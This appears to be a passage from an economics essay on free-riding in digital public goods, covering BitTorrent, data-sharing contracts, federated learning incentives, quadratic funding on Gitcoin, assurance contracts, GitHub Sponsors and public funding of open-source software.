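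BitTyrant still uploads, but BitThief, which Locher, Moore and colleagues present in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap*, downloads entire files without contributing any real data. A user can also reconnect under a new identity to erase a record of taking more than she gave, though other programs can prevent this by remembering her network address. In experiments by Sherman, Stavrou and colleagues on the research network PlanetLab, users who did not upload could seriously degrade the system. Reciprocity makes free-riding slower or more troublesome, but people who never intend to give can still exploit a system that lets newcomers receive before they give.

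### Trading data for data

BitTorrent distributes files that already exist. With pooled datasets, somebody also has to collect the data. Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026), in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, propose a contract for groups such as hospitals that may be unable to sell their data. Each pair exchanges data one for one, up to the smaller of the two amounts they have collected:

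data that i receives from j = min(xᵢ, xⱼ)

In the first worked example, where ten identical players have a benefit of 2√k and a unit cost of 1, this contract can eliminate under-provision. If the other nine collect 10 units each, a player who also collects 10 has access to 100 units. For each unit she cuts, she loses that unit and one from each other player, so she has no reason to collect less. All ten contributing 10 is therefore an equilibrium, and it is also the optimum. However, any equal contribution between 0.1 and 10 is also an equilibrium, so the contract does not guarantee the optimum. Hakim and colleagues prove that the highest equilibrium is at least as good for every player as any other, and they give a fast method for finding it.

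The contract works less well when players are very unequal. Suppose Ana collects data at a cost of 1 per unit and Ben at a cost of 4, with the same benefit function as before:

| | Ana collects | Ben collects | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No sharing** | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.25 |
| **One-for-one exchange** | 0.88 | 0.13 | 1.13 | 0.5 |
| **Full sharing** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

One-for-one exchange leaves both Ana and Ben better off than no sharing. But it keeps 0.75 units of Ana's data from Ben, although she would lose nothing by giving him a copy. Under full sharing, Ben free-rides completely, yet the total payoff is 3, compared with about 1.6 under the exchange. Preventing free-riding can therefore do more harm than free-riding does.

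A coordinator who doesn't know the players' costs and benefits has to ask them. Hakim and colleagues show that honest answers are an equilibrium if the coordinator can enforce the recommended amounts, or if it excludes anyone who supplies less and gives no credit to anyone who supplies more. Without enforcement, a player may understate how much she is willing to collect, which can lead others to collect more. She may then collect more than she said she would.

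Hakim and colleagues also consider networks in which some pairs cannot exchange data, for example because the law forbids a university to share with a company. Equilibria still exist, but there may no longer be one that everybody prefers. A player can be worse off when someone two links away collects more, because their shared neighbour may respond by collecting less.

### Free-riding in federated learning

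Federated learning lets several participants train a machine-learning model together without handing over their raw data. A server sends the current model to each participant, who trains it further on her own data and returns the updated version. The server averages the updates into a new shared model and repeats the process over many rounds.

In federated learning, a participant needs the shared model to train it, so she receives it even if her own data are useless. The server receives only what she sends back, which she can fake. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) lists ways to do this: returning the model unchanged, adding a little random noise to it, or calculating a plausible update from the difference between two successive models. Training usually still succeeds, but free-riders make the shared model worse.

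Honest participants can also contribute much less data than they have. In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) trained a model to recognise handwritten letters with four participants, two of whom had harder examples. Each wanted 70% accuracy on her own kind of data. When one randomly chosen participant used only a quarter of her training data, she still had a 94% chance of reaching this target by the tenth pass through the data. With a training method that asks for less data from participants who have already met their targets, her chance was 45%. This method reduced the temptation to hold back data but was far from removing it.

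Detection can help with faked updates. *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) estimates each participant's contribution from her updates and flags outliers. In experiments with five participants, one of them a free-rider, the method identified the free-rider most accurately in the middle and later phases of training. By then the free-rider had already received many versions of the model. The experiments also don't show whether the method would work if most participants were faking.

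### A model whose accuracy depends on the data supplied

Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, analyse what happens when everyone receives the full model. A participant's payoff is the accuracy of the model she receives minus a constant cost for each data point she supplies. As in the earlier contribution game with constant costs, only the participant with the lowest cost contributes, and she supplies only as much as she would alone. If the task is so hard that no participant would find it worth attempting alone, nobody contributes.

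They propose "accuracy shaping", in which the server gives each participant a model whose accuracy depends on how much data she supplies. Let m* be the amount she would collect alone:

- Up to m*, she receives a model that is only as accurate as her own data allow.
- Beyond m*, each extra data point raises the accuracy of her model by slightly more than c, so supplying it is always worthwhile.
- Once this accuracy reaches what the whole pool of data makes possible, she receives the full model. Further data then bring her less than they cost.

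The server can lower a model's accuracy by adding noise or training it on only part of the data.

Suppose ten hospitals each face a cost of 0.001 per data point, and m data points give an accuracy of 1 − 2/√m. An extra data point raises accuracy by 1/m^(3/2), which equals the cost when m is 100. Each hospital would therefore collect 100 data points alone and reach an accuracy of 80%. Under accuracy shaping, a hospital that supplies 200 receives a model with 90% accuracy. Each stops at about 261, where the accuracy on offer reaches that of the full model:

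0.8 + 0.001 × (261 − 100) ≈ 1 − 2/√2610 ≈ 0.96

| | Total data points | Accuracy | Sum of payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each hospital trains alone** | 1,000 | 80% | 7.0 |
| **Everyone gets the full model** | 100 | 80% | 7.9 |
| **Optimum for the hospitals** | 464 | 91% | 8.6 |
| **Accuracy shaping** | 2,608 | 96% | 7.0 |

In equilibrium, every hospital supplies enough data to receive the full model, so the server never has to carry out its threat. The scheme therefore avoids the waste of a paywall, which excludes people even when it works as planned. But Karimireddy and colleagues prove that each hospital's payoff is the same as if it had trained alone, because the mechanism uses the whole gain from cooperation to obtain more data.

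They argue that more data will probably benefit society most in the long run. That may be right if the hospitals' own payoffs leave out much of the benefit to patients. If the payoffs already include it, the scheme collects far too much data and is worse than letting nine hospitals free-ride. A less demanding rule would then reach the optimum in this example. It would give the full model to any hospital that supplies about 46 data points and give the rest models trained only on their own data.

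Karimireddy and colleagues also simulated 10,000 participants facing a task that none would attempt alone. With the mechanism in place, the participants supplied data. But such a task also has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, which the platform can rule out by committing to supply some data itself.

The main version of the mechanism assumes that the server's operator knows everyone's costs and how accuracy depends on data, that all data points are equally useful, and that nobody submits fake ones. The operator must also carry out the threat to withhold the full model from a hospital that supplies too little data. Once the data is in, sharing the full model would help that hospital at no extra expense, so an operator who cared about participants would be tempted to share it.

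### Participants with different data

A children's hospital and a hospital for the elderly may both want a diagnostic model, but each needs it to work on its own patients. In the framework of Blum and colleagues, each participant wants to reach a minimum accuracy on her own task while supplying as little data as possible. An equilibrium is stable if no participant could supply less and still reach her target, and envy-free if no participant could still reach her target after swapping contributions with someone who supplies less.

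An envy-free equilibrium exists whenever the group can meet everyone's targets, because all participants can supply the same amount. A stable equilibrium exists if small changes in contributions have only limited effects on accuracy, but it may not exist if each participant supplies either one sample or none. In the counterexample from Blum and colleagues, each of three participants can reach her target with her own sample or with that of the participant before her, which is the same structure as the one-way ring of developers.

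Even a stable equilibrium may use far more data than necessary. Suppose a central hospital and 100 others each want a gain of 1. Each hospital gains 1 from every unit of data it supplies itself. The central hospital also gains 0.1 from every unit the others supply, and each of them gains 0.1 from every unit it supplies, but the others gain nothing from each other's data. The least data that would satisfy everyone is 10 units, all from the central hospital. But the central hospital needs only 1 unit for itself, so it would cut back. In the only stable equilibrium, it supplies nothing and the others supply 1 unit each, for a total of 100. Blum and colleagues prove that the ratio of the equilibrium total to the smallest sufficient total can grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of participants, for envy-free equilibria as well as stable ones.

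In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) require each participant to reach her target accuracy with a given probability. In a version of their example, Alice and Bob need a model that can recognise two kinds of case. Nine in ten of Alice's cases are of one kind, and nine in ten of Bob's are of the other. If they label one case each, they have an 82% chance of covering both kinds, so two cases are enough if they need only an 80% chance. But there is also an equilibrium in which Bob labels nothing and Alice has to label 16 cases to have an 80% chance of covering both kinds.

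Alice and Bob also have the cheaper equilibrium available. Procaccia and colleagues show that other groups may have no equilibrium without randomised choices, and that even the cheapest equilibrium can cost any number of times more than the optimum. They propose that a planner decide how much each participant should supply and pay her exactly what her samples cost. Finding the cheapest plan is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm can find one whose cost is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Since payments cover the full cost, participants have no reason to misreport what kind of data they have. This remedy excludes no one, but it requires money and the power to make participants supply the agreed amounts.

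### Payments among members

Excluding outsiders can also make payments between members easier to sustain. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two payment rules for a shared model that only participants receive. Under both rules, the payments add up to zero, so neither needs outside money.

One rule pays each participant according to her Shapley value, which is the average amount her data raise the group's total benefit when she joins, taken over every possible order of joining. This ties rewards closely to contributions, but it leads people to contribute too much because it also rewards each participant for what her data would be worth if the others had supplied none. Suppose there are two identical participants, each of whom gets a benefit of 2√k from k units of data in total, and each unit costs its supplier 1. Together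 they supply 1 unit under free access and about 5.8 under the Shapley rule, while the optimum is 4. The sum of their payoffs under the Shapley rule is still about 3.8, close to the maximum of 4 and better than the 3 they get under free access.

The other rule uses personal prices like Lindahl's. Participants propose contributions and prices for everyone, and each faces prices that she cannot influence. Alkarmi and colleagues show that every equilibrium reaches the welfare optimum, provided each participant's data are useful to at least three people in the group. Under mild conditions, everyone also does at least as well as by training alone, which the Shapley rule cannot guarantee when participants' data differ. However, the rule no longer matches each person's reward to her contribution.

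*Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) proposes rewarding participants through a separate scoring function rather than directly for the accuracy of the shared model. Under this scheme, free-riding is not an equilibrium in the paper's model. It is harder to say whether any of these schemes would work with real hospitals or companies, because the results assume that participants know their costs and respond precisely to small changes in reward.

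### Charging only some users

An owner can charge some users and let the rest in for free. If the manual's author could charge €4 to each of the five readers who value it most and let the others read it for free, she would raise the full €20 without turning anyone away, and the surplus would be €35. But those five readers are hard to identify, since they have the usual reason to hide what they would pay. Owners therefore look for a visible difference in how people use the resource. Digitopoly gives the example of newspapers that let anyone read single articles but charge for wider access to the archive.

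In dual licensing, a developer publishes code under a free licence that requires anyone who distributes a product containing it to publish that product's source code too. Companies that want to keep their own code secret can buy a commercial licence without this condition. These sales provide the income, while hobbyists and open-source projects keep free access. The database MySQL and the Qt toolkit for building user interfaces are well-known examples.

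Under dual licensing, a small company with a closed product may value the code at less than the fee and go without it. A large one may avoid paying by running the code only on its own servers, since many copyleft licences do not count this as distribution. To sell commercial licences, the developer also needs rights to all the code, so it usually asks outside contributors to grant it rights to theirs. Volunteers may be less willing to fix bugs if only one company can sell the result.

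Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service from the Wikimedia Foundation, distinguishes users by the volume and speed of their access. It offers companies such as search engines and AI developers fast, reliable feeds of Wikipedia's content. It charges for server capacity and technical support, which are rival, while the non-rival articles remain free for anyone to copy and reuse.

A company will pay for such a service only if it is better than copying pages for free. Noroozian and colleagues report that the bandwidth used to download images and other media from Wikimedia has grown by 50% since January 2024, which suggests that free copying remains attractive. Blocking automated copying would strengthen the incentive to pay, but current methods are crude. The usual one is a file called robots.txt, which lists the programs that a site's operators want to keep out. Some programs ignore the file or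 give a false name, while those that obey it include programs that collect pages for researchers and web archives. A block meant for AI companies can thus exclude users whose access costs little and benefits the public.

Paid access can cover the cost of servers without giving anyone a reason to write, because the fees go to the foundation and the volunteers who write the articles are unpaid. Noroozian and colleagues point out that the digital commons has no single owner who could receive compensation on everyone's behalf. A proposal to share AI companies' income with software maintainers faces less of this difficulty, since a package often has a known maintainer, whereas hundreds of people may have edited one encyclopedia article. The effect of paid access on volunteers is also hard to isolate. If editing fell after AI companies started to pay, the cause could equally be resentment of the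 deals or the loss of Wikipedia's readers to chatbots.

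## Funding schemes in use

A sponsor can keep a digital resource free for everyone by paying for it, but must first decide which projects to fund. Users know which projects they depend on, yet each has a reason to let others pay. Some schemes use small donations from users to decide how to allocate a sponsor's money. Others leave the whole cost to users, employers or governments.

### Quadratic funding

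Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, propose that a sponsor top up donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots. Vitalik Buterin is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain platform whose developers later tried the idea. If donor i gives cᵢ, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The sponsor adds nothing to a single donation of $100. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. With only 99 such donors it would have received $9,801, so the hundredth donor's dollar brings in $199. Small donors to popular projects get the largest subsidy because they are the most tempted to free-ride.

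To see why this can restore efficient provision, consider a donor's last dollar. It raises the project's funding by (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)/√cᵢ dollars. She goes on giving until the benefit she gets from that extra funding has fallen to $1, which means that

fᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ / (√c₁ + … + √cₙ)

Adding up this equation for all donors gives 1 on the right-hand side. The donors' marginal benefits therefore add up to the cost of one more dollar of funding, which is Samuelson's condition.

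In the first worked example, ten identical players together supplied 1 unit instead of the optimal 100. Under quadratic funding, each gives 1 and the sponsor adds 90, for a total of 100. If one player has twice the benefit of the others, she gives 4 and each of the others gives 1, and the total is 121, the same as under Lindahl prices. Setting Lindahl prices requires first finding out what the good is worth to each player, whereas under quadratic funding the donations reveal it.

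The proof assumes that donors act independently, that nobody donates under several names, that the sponsor can afford any match and that donors don't care where the match comes from. The last assumption fails if the donors pay for the match. If the ten players cover it through equal taxes and take this into account, total funding falls to about 28.

### When the matching pool is limited

The match grows much faster than the donations. A hundred donations of $1 require a match of $9,900, and 200 require $39,800. Buterin and colleagues therefore suggest a version in which the sponsor pays only a share α of the full match:

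F = α(√c₁ + … + √cₙ)² + (1 − α)(c₁ + … + cₙ)

For the ten identical players, this gives:

| Share of the match paid, α | Donations | Sponsor's payment | Total funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **0.1** | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| **0.5** | 5.5 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| **1** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

A sponsor with a small budget thus improves on voluntary donations but falls far short of the optimum. In practice, the sponsor usually fixes the size of the pool, and α falls as donations come in, so a donation to one project reduces the match for the others. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini, 2020) examined donations on Gitcoin, which funds projects linked to Ethereum, and found that the matching money ran out early in each round.

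### Fake accounts and collusion

The formula pays more for many small donations than for one large one, so a donor can gain by pretending to be many people. Buterin and colleagues give an example with α = 0.1 in which a fraudster sets up a sham project and donates $10 to it from each of 20 fake accounts, paying $200 and getting $400 back. The $400 leaves out the unmatched part of their formula, which returns another $180. They conclude that fraud pays only with more than ten identities, but two are enough once the unmatched part is included, because the fraudster recovers everything she paid in and keeps whatever the sponsor adds.

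Real people can do the same by agreement. Suppose 100 people each put $1,000 into a sham project and share the proceeds. On the same simplified calculation, the project receives $1 million and each member gets $10,000. But a member who secretly pays nothing still gets $9,801 and keeps her $1,000, which leaves her $801 better off than if she had paid. Members therefore have an incentive to free-ride, and the cartel will probably collapse unless they can check on each other. A fraudster who controls all the accounts does not have this problem.

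Sponsors can't simply reject donors who coordinate, because honest donors coordinate too. People who work on the same software talk to each other and may fund the same library for good reasons. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is meant to build communities but works as intended only if donors have no strong ties outside it.

Gitcoin has changed the formula twice to deal with this. The first change, which Buterin proposed in *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, limits how much of the match any one pair of donors can bring in. Under the original formula, the full match is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair bringing in 2√(cᵢcⱼ), so 100 donors of $1 form 4,950 pairs that bring in $2 each. Buterin points out that two donors who each put a large sum into a sham project can then extract a subsidy proportional to that sum, limited only by the pool. Gitcoin used the new formula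 in its third round in 2019. An analysis of seventh-round data in the discussion under that proposal found that projects tended to receive less under the new formula, but the reductions were $100 or less.

The pairwise limit does not stop a larger group from spreading its subsidy over many pairs. RadicalxChange's *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* reports that the limit fails the paper's technical test of resistance to collusion, and proposes connection-oriented cluster matching instead. This method measures how closely a project's donors are connected and gives more to projects whose support comes from different groups. Giveth, a donation platform that has adopted the method, dates the idea to a paper from December 2022. Gitcoin's *Leveling the Field* (2024) presents it as a defence against fake accounts and coordinated groups.

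These defences can also hurt honest projects. In Gitcoin's 24th round, a tool called Recon ranked fifth in the amount donated and 13th in number of donors, but only 28th in matching money. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) attributes this partly to the fact that only nine of the donations, worth about $150, were eligible for a match, which required donors to pass an identity check and give more than $1. Four of those nine donors had supported only Recon, and cluster matching gives such donations much less weight. A fake account is likely to show this pattern, but so is a programmer who depends on one library and has no interest in the rest of the platform.

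### The record of Gitcoin's rounds

Gitcoin Grants has distributed more than $60 million, according to Gitcoin (2026). Donors' own money was often concentrated. Buterin's *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (2019) reports that four donations above $10,000 made up nearly half of that round's total. Without matching, a few wealthy donors would have decided where much of the money went.

The 24th round, in October 2025, distributed about $1.8 million through six different mechanisms, with only $300,000 of it going through quadratic matching. In that part of the round, about 1,286 people gave $36,657 to 78 projects, an average of $28.50 per person. Gitcoin compares this with $95,278 for 235 projects in the previous round. Donors gave about 12 cents for each dollar of the sponsor's money that their donations helped allocate. This low ratio does not in itself mean that the scheme failed,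 since the ten players in the worked example also supply only a tenth of the money.

Caps on matching removed much of the formula's effect. In the section for developer tools, no project could receive more than $10,000 of the $200,000 pool, and ten of the 55 projects reached this limit. Among those ten, Human Passport, with 604 donors, received the same match as DeVouch, with about 29. Once a project reaches the cap, another donor adds only her own donation, so her incentive to free-ride is as strong as it would be without matching.

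The round's organisers also concluded that quadratic funding overlooked the less visible layers of infrastructure. In the section for shared standards and data, money went mainly to analytics and other visible tools. The proof assumes that donors know how much each project benefits them, but someone who uses an application may never have heard of the library it depends on, or of that library's own dependencies.

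Gitcoin has since moved away from large rounds for open-source projects. In May 2025, it shut down the unit that built its grants software, explaining that the unit's costs had exceeded its revenue for some time. In early 2026, *Gitcoin d/acc 2026 Funding Initiative* (Mathilda DV.eth, 2026) proposed replacing the rounds with smaller campaigns on a single theme, for which outside partners would at least match Gitcoin's money. The plans had changed again by the middle of the year, when *Gitcoin DAO* (MathildaDV, 2026) described a shift from open-source software to local public goods, such as jobs, mutual aid and physical space. The matching pool still held about $10.2 million on 23 July, and Gitcoin (2026) intends to keep using quadratic funding outside the blockchain world. Software projects that relied on the rounds may lose this income regardless of how useful they are or how many donors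 they have.

### Assurance contracts

In an assurance contract, the organiser sets a target and collects pledges only if they reach it. The scheme uses no matching pool. In an earlier example, ten readers each valued a new chapter of a manual at €3, and writing it cost €20. Suppose the author asks each for €2 and needs all ten pledges. If the other nine have pledged, the tenth reader will pledge too, because she can either pay €2 for something worth €3 to her or refuse and get nothing.

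Nobody pledging is also an equilibrium, because one pledge on its own changes nothing. The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy in 1998, which Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) explains for general readers. If the campaign fails, the organiser returns all pledges and pays each pledger a bonus. With a bonus of €0.50, a reader who pledges gains €1 if everyone else does too, and €0.50 if anyone does not. A reader who refuses gains nothing in either case. Pledging is her best choice whatever the others do, so the campaign succeeds and the author never has to pay the bonus.

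This argument holds only if every pledge is necessary. If there are 15 readers and ten pledges are enough, each reader would prefer to be one of the five who don't pay. The author can ask all 15 for a smaller amount, but then the campaign can fail because a single reader dislikes the manual or misses the message.

Buterin and colleagues raise a different objection, that the result depends on the good being worth much more at the target than just below it. This is true of a feature that is useless until it is finished, but a manual with nine chapters is nearly as good as one with ten. An author who has raised €19 would be tempted to take the money and write a little less. If readers expect this, their pledges are no longer essential, so they again have a reason to hold back.

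Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested refund bonuses with 280 students at Purdue University. In groups of ten, students had two minutes to pledge towards projects that cost 300 experimental dollars. Each student's private value for a project was drawn at random between 20 and 100, and every project was worth more to the group than it cost. Students could see all pledges as they came in. Some campaigns paid a 20% bonus on all pledges if they failed, and others paid it only on pledges from the first minute.

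| | Share of projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund only** | 43.5% | 86 |
| **Bonus on all pledges** | 60.5% | 29 |
| **Bonus on early pledges** | 67.0% | 50 |

Without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly usually failed, and about 22% of students pledged nothing in the failed ones. With a bonus, that share fell to about 8%. The difference in success between the two kinds of bonus could be due to chance, but based on average pledges, a failed campaign cost the organiser about 40 experimental dollars with the early bonus and 54 with the other. Even with bonuses, at least a third of worthwhile projects failed, partly because students waited until the last seconds for others to pay.

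The students knew what each project was worth to them, and the experimenters provided the bonuses. A volunteer raising €20,000 for a new version of her library would have to risk several thousand euros of her own, but donors may take her willingness to do so as a sign that the project is strong. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024) argue in *Signaling Quality* that organisers with strong projects are more likely to offer bonuses because they are less likely to have to pay them, and report an experiment that supports this.

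Evidence from software itself is more limited. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes a prototype in which users fund changes to a shared system. Each campaign has a funding target, as in an assurance contract, but is tied to a solution that a developer has already submitted. This lowers donors' risk of paying for work that never appears but raises the developer's risk, since the campaign may miss its target after she has done the work. A working prototype can't show whether users would pledge enough to keep developers interested.

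### Sponsoring developers directly

GitHub Sponsors, which GitHub launched in May 2019, lets users make monthly or one-time payments to developers. Developers can offer small rewards in return, but their code usually remains free for everyone. GitHub matched donations early on, and when *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) appeared, the company was matching up to $5,000 during a developer's first year.

The number of developers who can receive payments rose from 14,892 in June 2022 to 49,148 in March 2026, according to *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026). The number who receive a useful income may be far smaller, since developers can open an account without having any sponsors. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that 76.3% of sponsors had sponsored somebody only once. It counts Caleb Porzio, a developer with 1,314 sponsors, among the very successful cases.

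Several studies link payments to more work, but none isolates the effect of the money. *GitHub Sponsors* cites earlier research in which projects that received donations had more commits (saved changes to the code) for a short time afterwards and resolved issues faster. That research also found that active and popular projects were more likely to attract donations. In *My GitHub Sponsors profile is live!* (2024), developers were more active in the week they advertised their profile on Twitter than in the week before or after. They may have worked harder to attract sponsors, or advertised when they had something new to show. The difference in commits was small, and a rise that fades after a week is poor evidence that sponsorship pays for sustained maintenance.

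To find out whether payments displace voluntary work, researchers would also have to follow the unpaid contributors to the same projects. In the contribution game with constant unit costs, a grant that pays somebody for half a unit displaces half a unit of voluntary work, so the total does not change. With the rising costs used earlier, ten players supply 4.64 units without a grant. A grant that pays for one more unit displaces only about 0.31 units of voluntary work, so the total rises to 5.33. Payments are therefore most likely to add to the total when volunteers are already near their limits. The game leaves out resentment, which could make volunteers withdraw further if a colleague is paid for work they do for free, and gratitude, which could have the opposite effect.

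### Companies and their employees

Organisations contribute to open source mainly through their employees' labour. The *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report* (2024), by GitHub, the Linux Foundation and Harvard University, draws on a survey of 159 organisations, which together contributed $1.7 billion a year. Employees' working time made up 86% of this. Extrapolating to all organisations active in open source, the researchers estimated a total of $7.7 billion a year. If the same proportions hold, about $1.1 billion of that is money and the rest is labour.

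The respondents contributed about $10.7 million each on average, but the median was a little over half a million, according to TechRadar's *Open source software is now a multi-billion dollar industry*. A few very large contributors therefore dominate the total, and the extrapolated figure depends heavily on how many other contributors of that size exist. Organisations that take open source seriously may also have been more willing to answer. Carter and Woodward (2024), in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, describe such investment as opaque, which was a reason for doing the survey.

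An employer can contribute out of self-interest. A company that runs its business on a database gains from fixing the database's faults, even if competitors get the fixes for free, but it has no reason to fix problems that affect only others. Some of the $7.7 billion may also pay for work that volunteers would have done anyway. If a company hires a volunteer to continue work she used to do in her evenings, the survey counts her salary as a contribution, although the project may gain only the extra hours.

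Some companies also give money to projects they do not control. In October 2026, Sentry pledged $1 million to maintainers, foundations and software that its own products depend on, according to Linuxiac's *Sentry Pledges $1 Million to Open Source Maintainers* (2026). The Linux Foundation has announced $12.5 million in grants from several organisations for open-source security. Pooling money through a foundation lets donors share the cost of finding weak projects, but each can still hope that the others will contribute enough. These sums are small compared with the value of employees' time, and together they amount to less than 0.2% of the survey's annual estimate.

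### Public funds

Governments can require everyone to pay. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which began as a fund in 2022, uses public money to pay maintainers of basic software for specific work, such as security improvements. One of its larger investments was €1 million for GNOME, a desktop environment for Linux. The agency chooses software for its importance to other software, so it can support the less visible libraries that donors in Gitcoin's rounds tended to miss.

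In June 2026, the Dutch NLnet Foundation awarded grants to 67 projects, ranging from open hardware to applications, under the European Union's Next Generation Internet initiative (APC, *67 open technology projects awarded NGI grants*, 2026). Developers apply with their own ideas, so officials don't need to know in advance what is missing, but they do have to judge the proposals.

The number of grants is a poor measure of what they achieve. A funded project may finish its security review on time, but the maintainer might have done part of the work anyway, or a company might have paid for it. One way to measure the effect of a grant is to compare applicants who narrowly won one with those who narrowly missed out.

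### Who can still free-ride

Each scheme asks different people for money and needs different information:

| | Who pays | What somebody has to know | Who can still free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic funding** | Mostly a sponsor | What a project is worth to each donor, and that each donor is one real person | Owners of fake accounts, and other potential sponsors |
| **Assurance contract** | Users | A target that enough users will meet | Users whose pledges are not needed |
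| **GitHub Sponsors** | Individuals and companies | Which developers they depend on | Anyone who uses the code |
| **Employees' time** | Employers | What their own products need | Companies that use the same software |
| **Public fund** | Taxpayers | Which software matters and what work it lacks | Users in other countries |

In the worked example with ten identical players, an assurance contract can also reach the optimum of 100 units, without a sponsor. Each player has to pledge 10, whereas under quadratic funding each gives 1 and the sponsor pays the rest. A group with a reliable list of members but no sponsor may therefore do better with an assurance contract. No organiser could make every pledge essential for a library with thousands of anonymous users, but a matching pool still gives each user a reason to donate something.

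Matching gives no one a reason to fill the pool, since potential sponsors can free-ride on each other too. Taxes solve this problem within a country, but programmers everywhere can use the code that German taxpayers pay for. Ten similar countries that each consider only their own citizens face the same incentives as the ten players in the contribution game. European Union funding reduces the problem among the 27 members, because each pays its share of the common budget whether or not its own developers win the grants.
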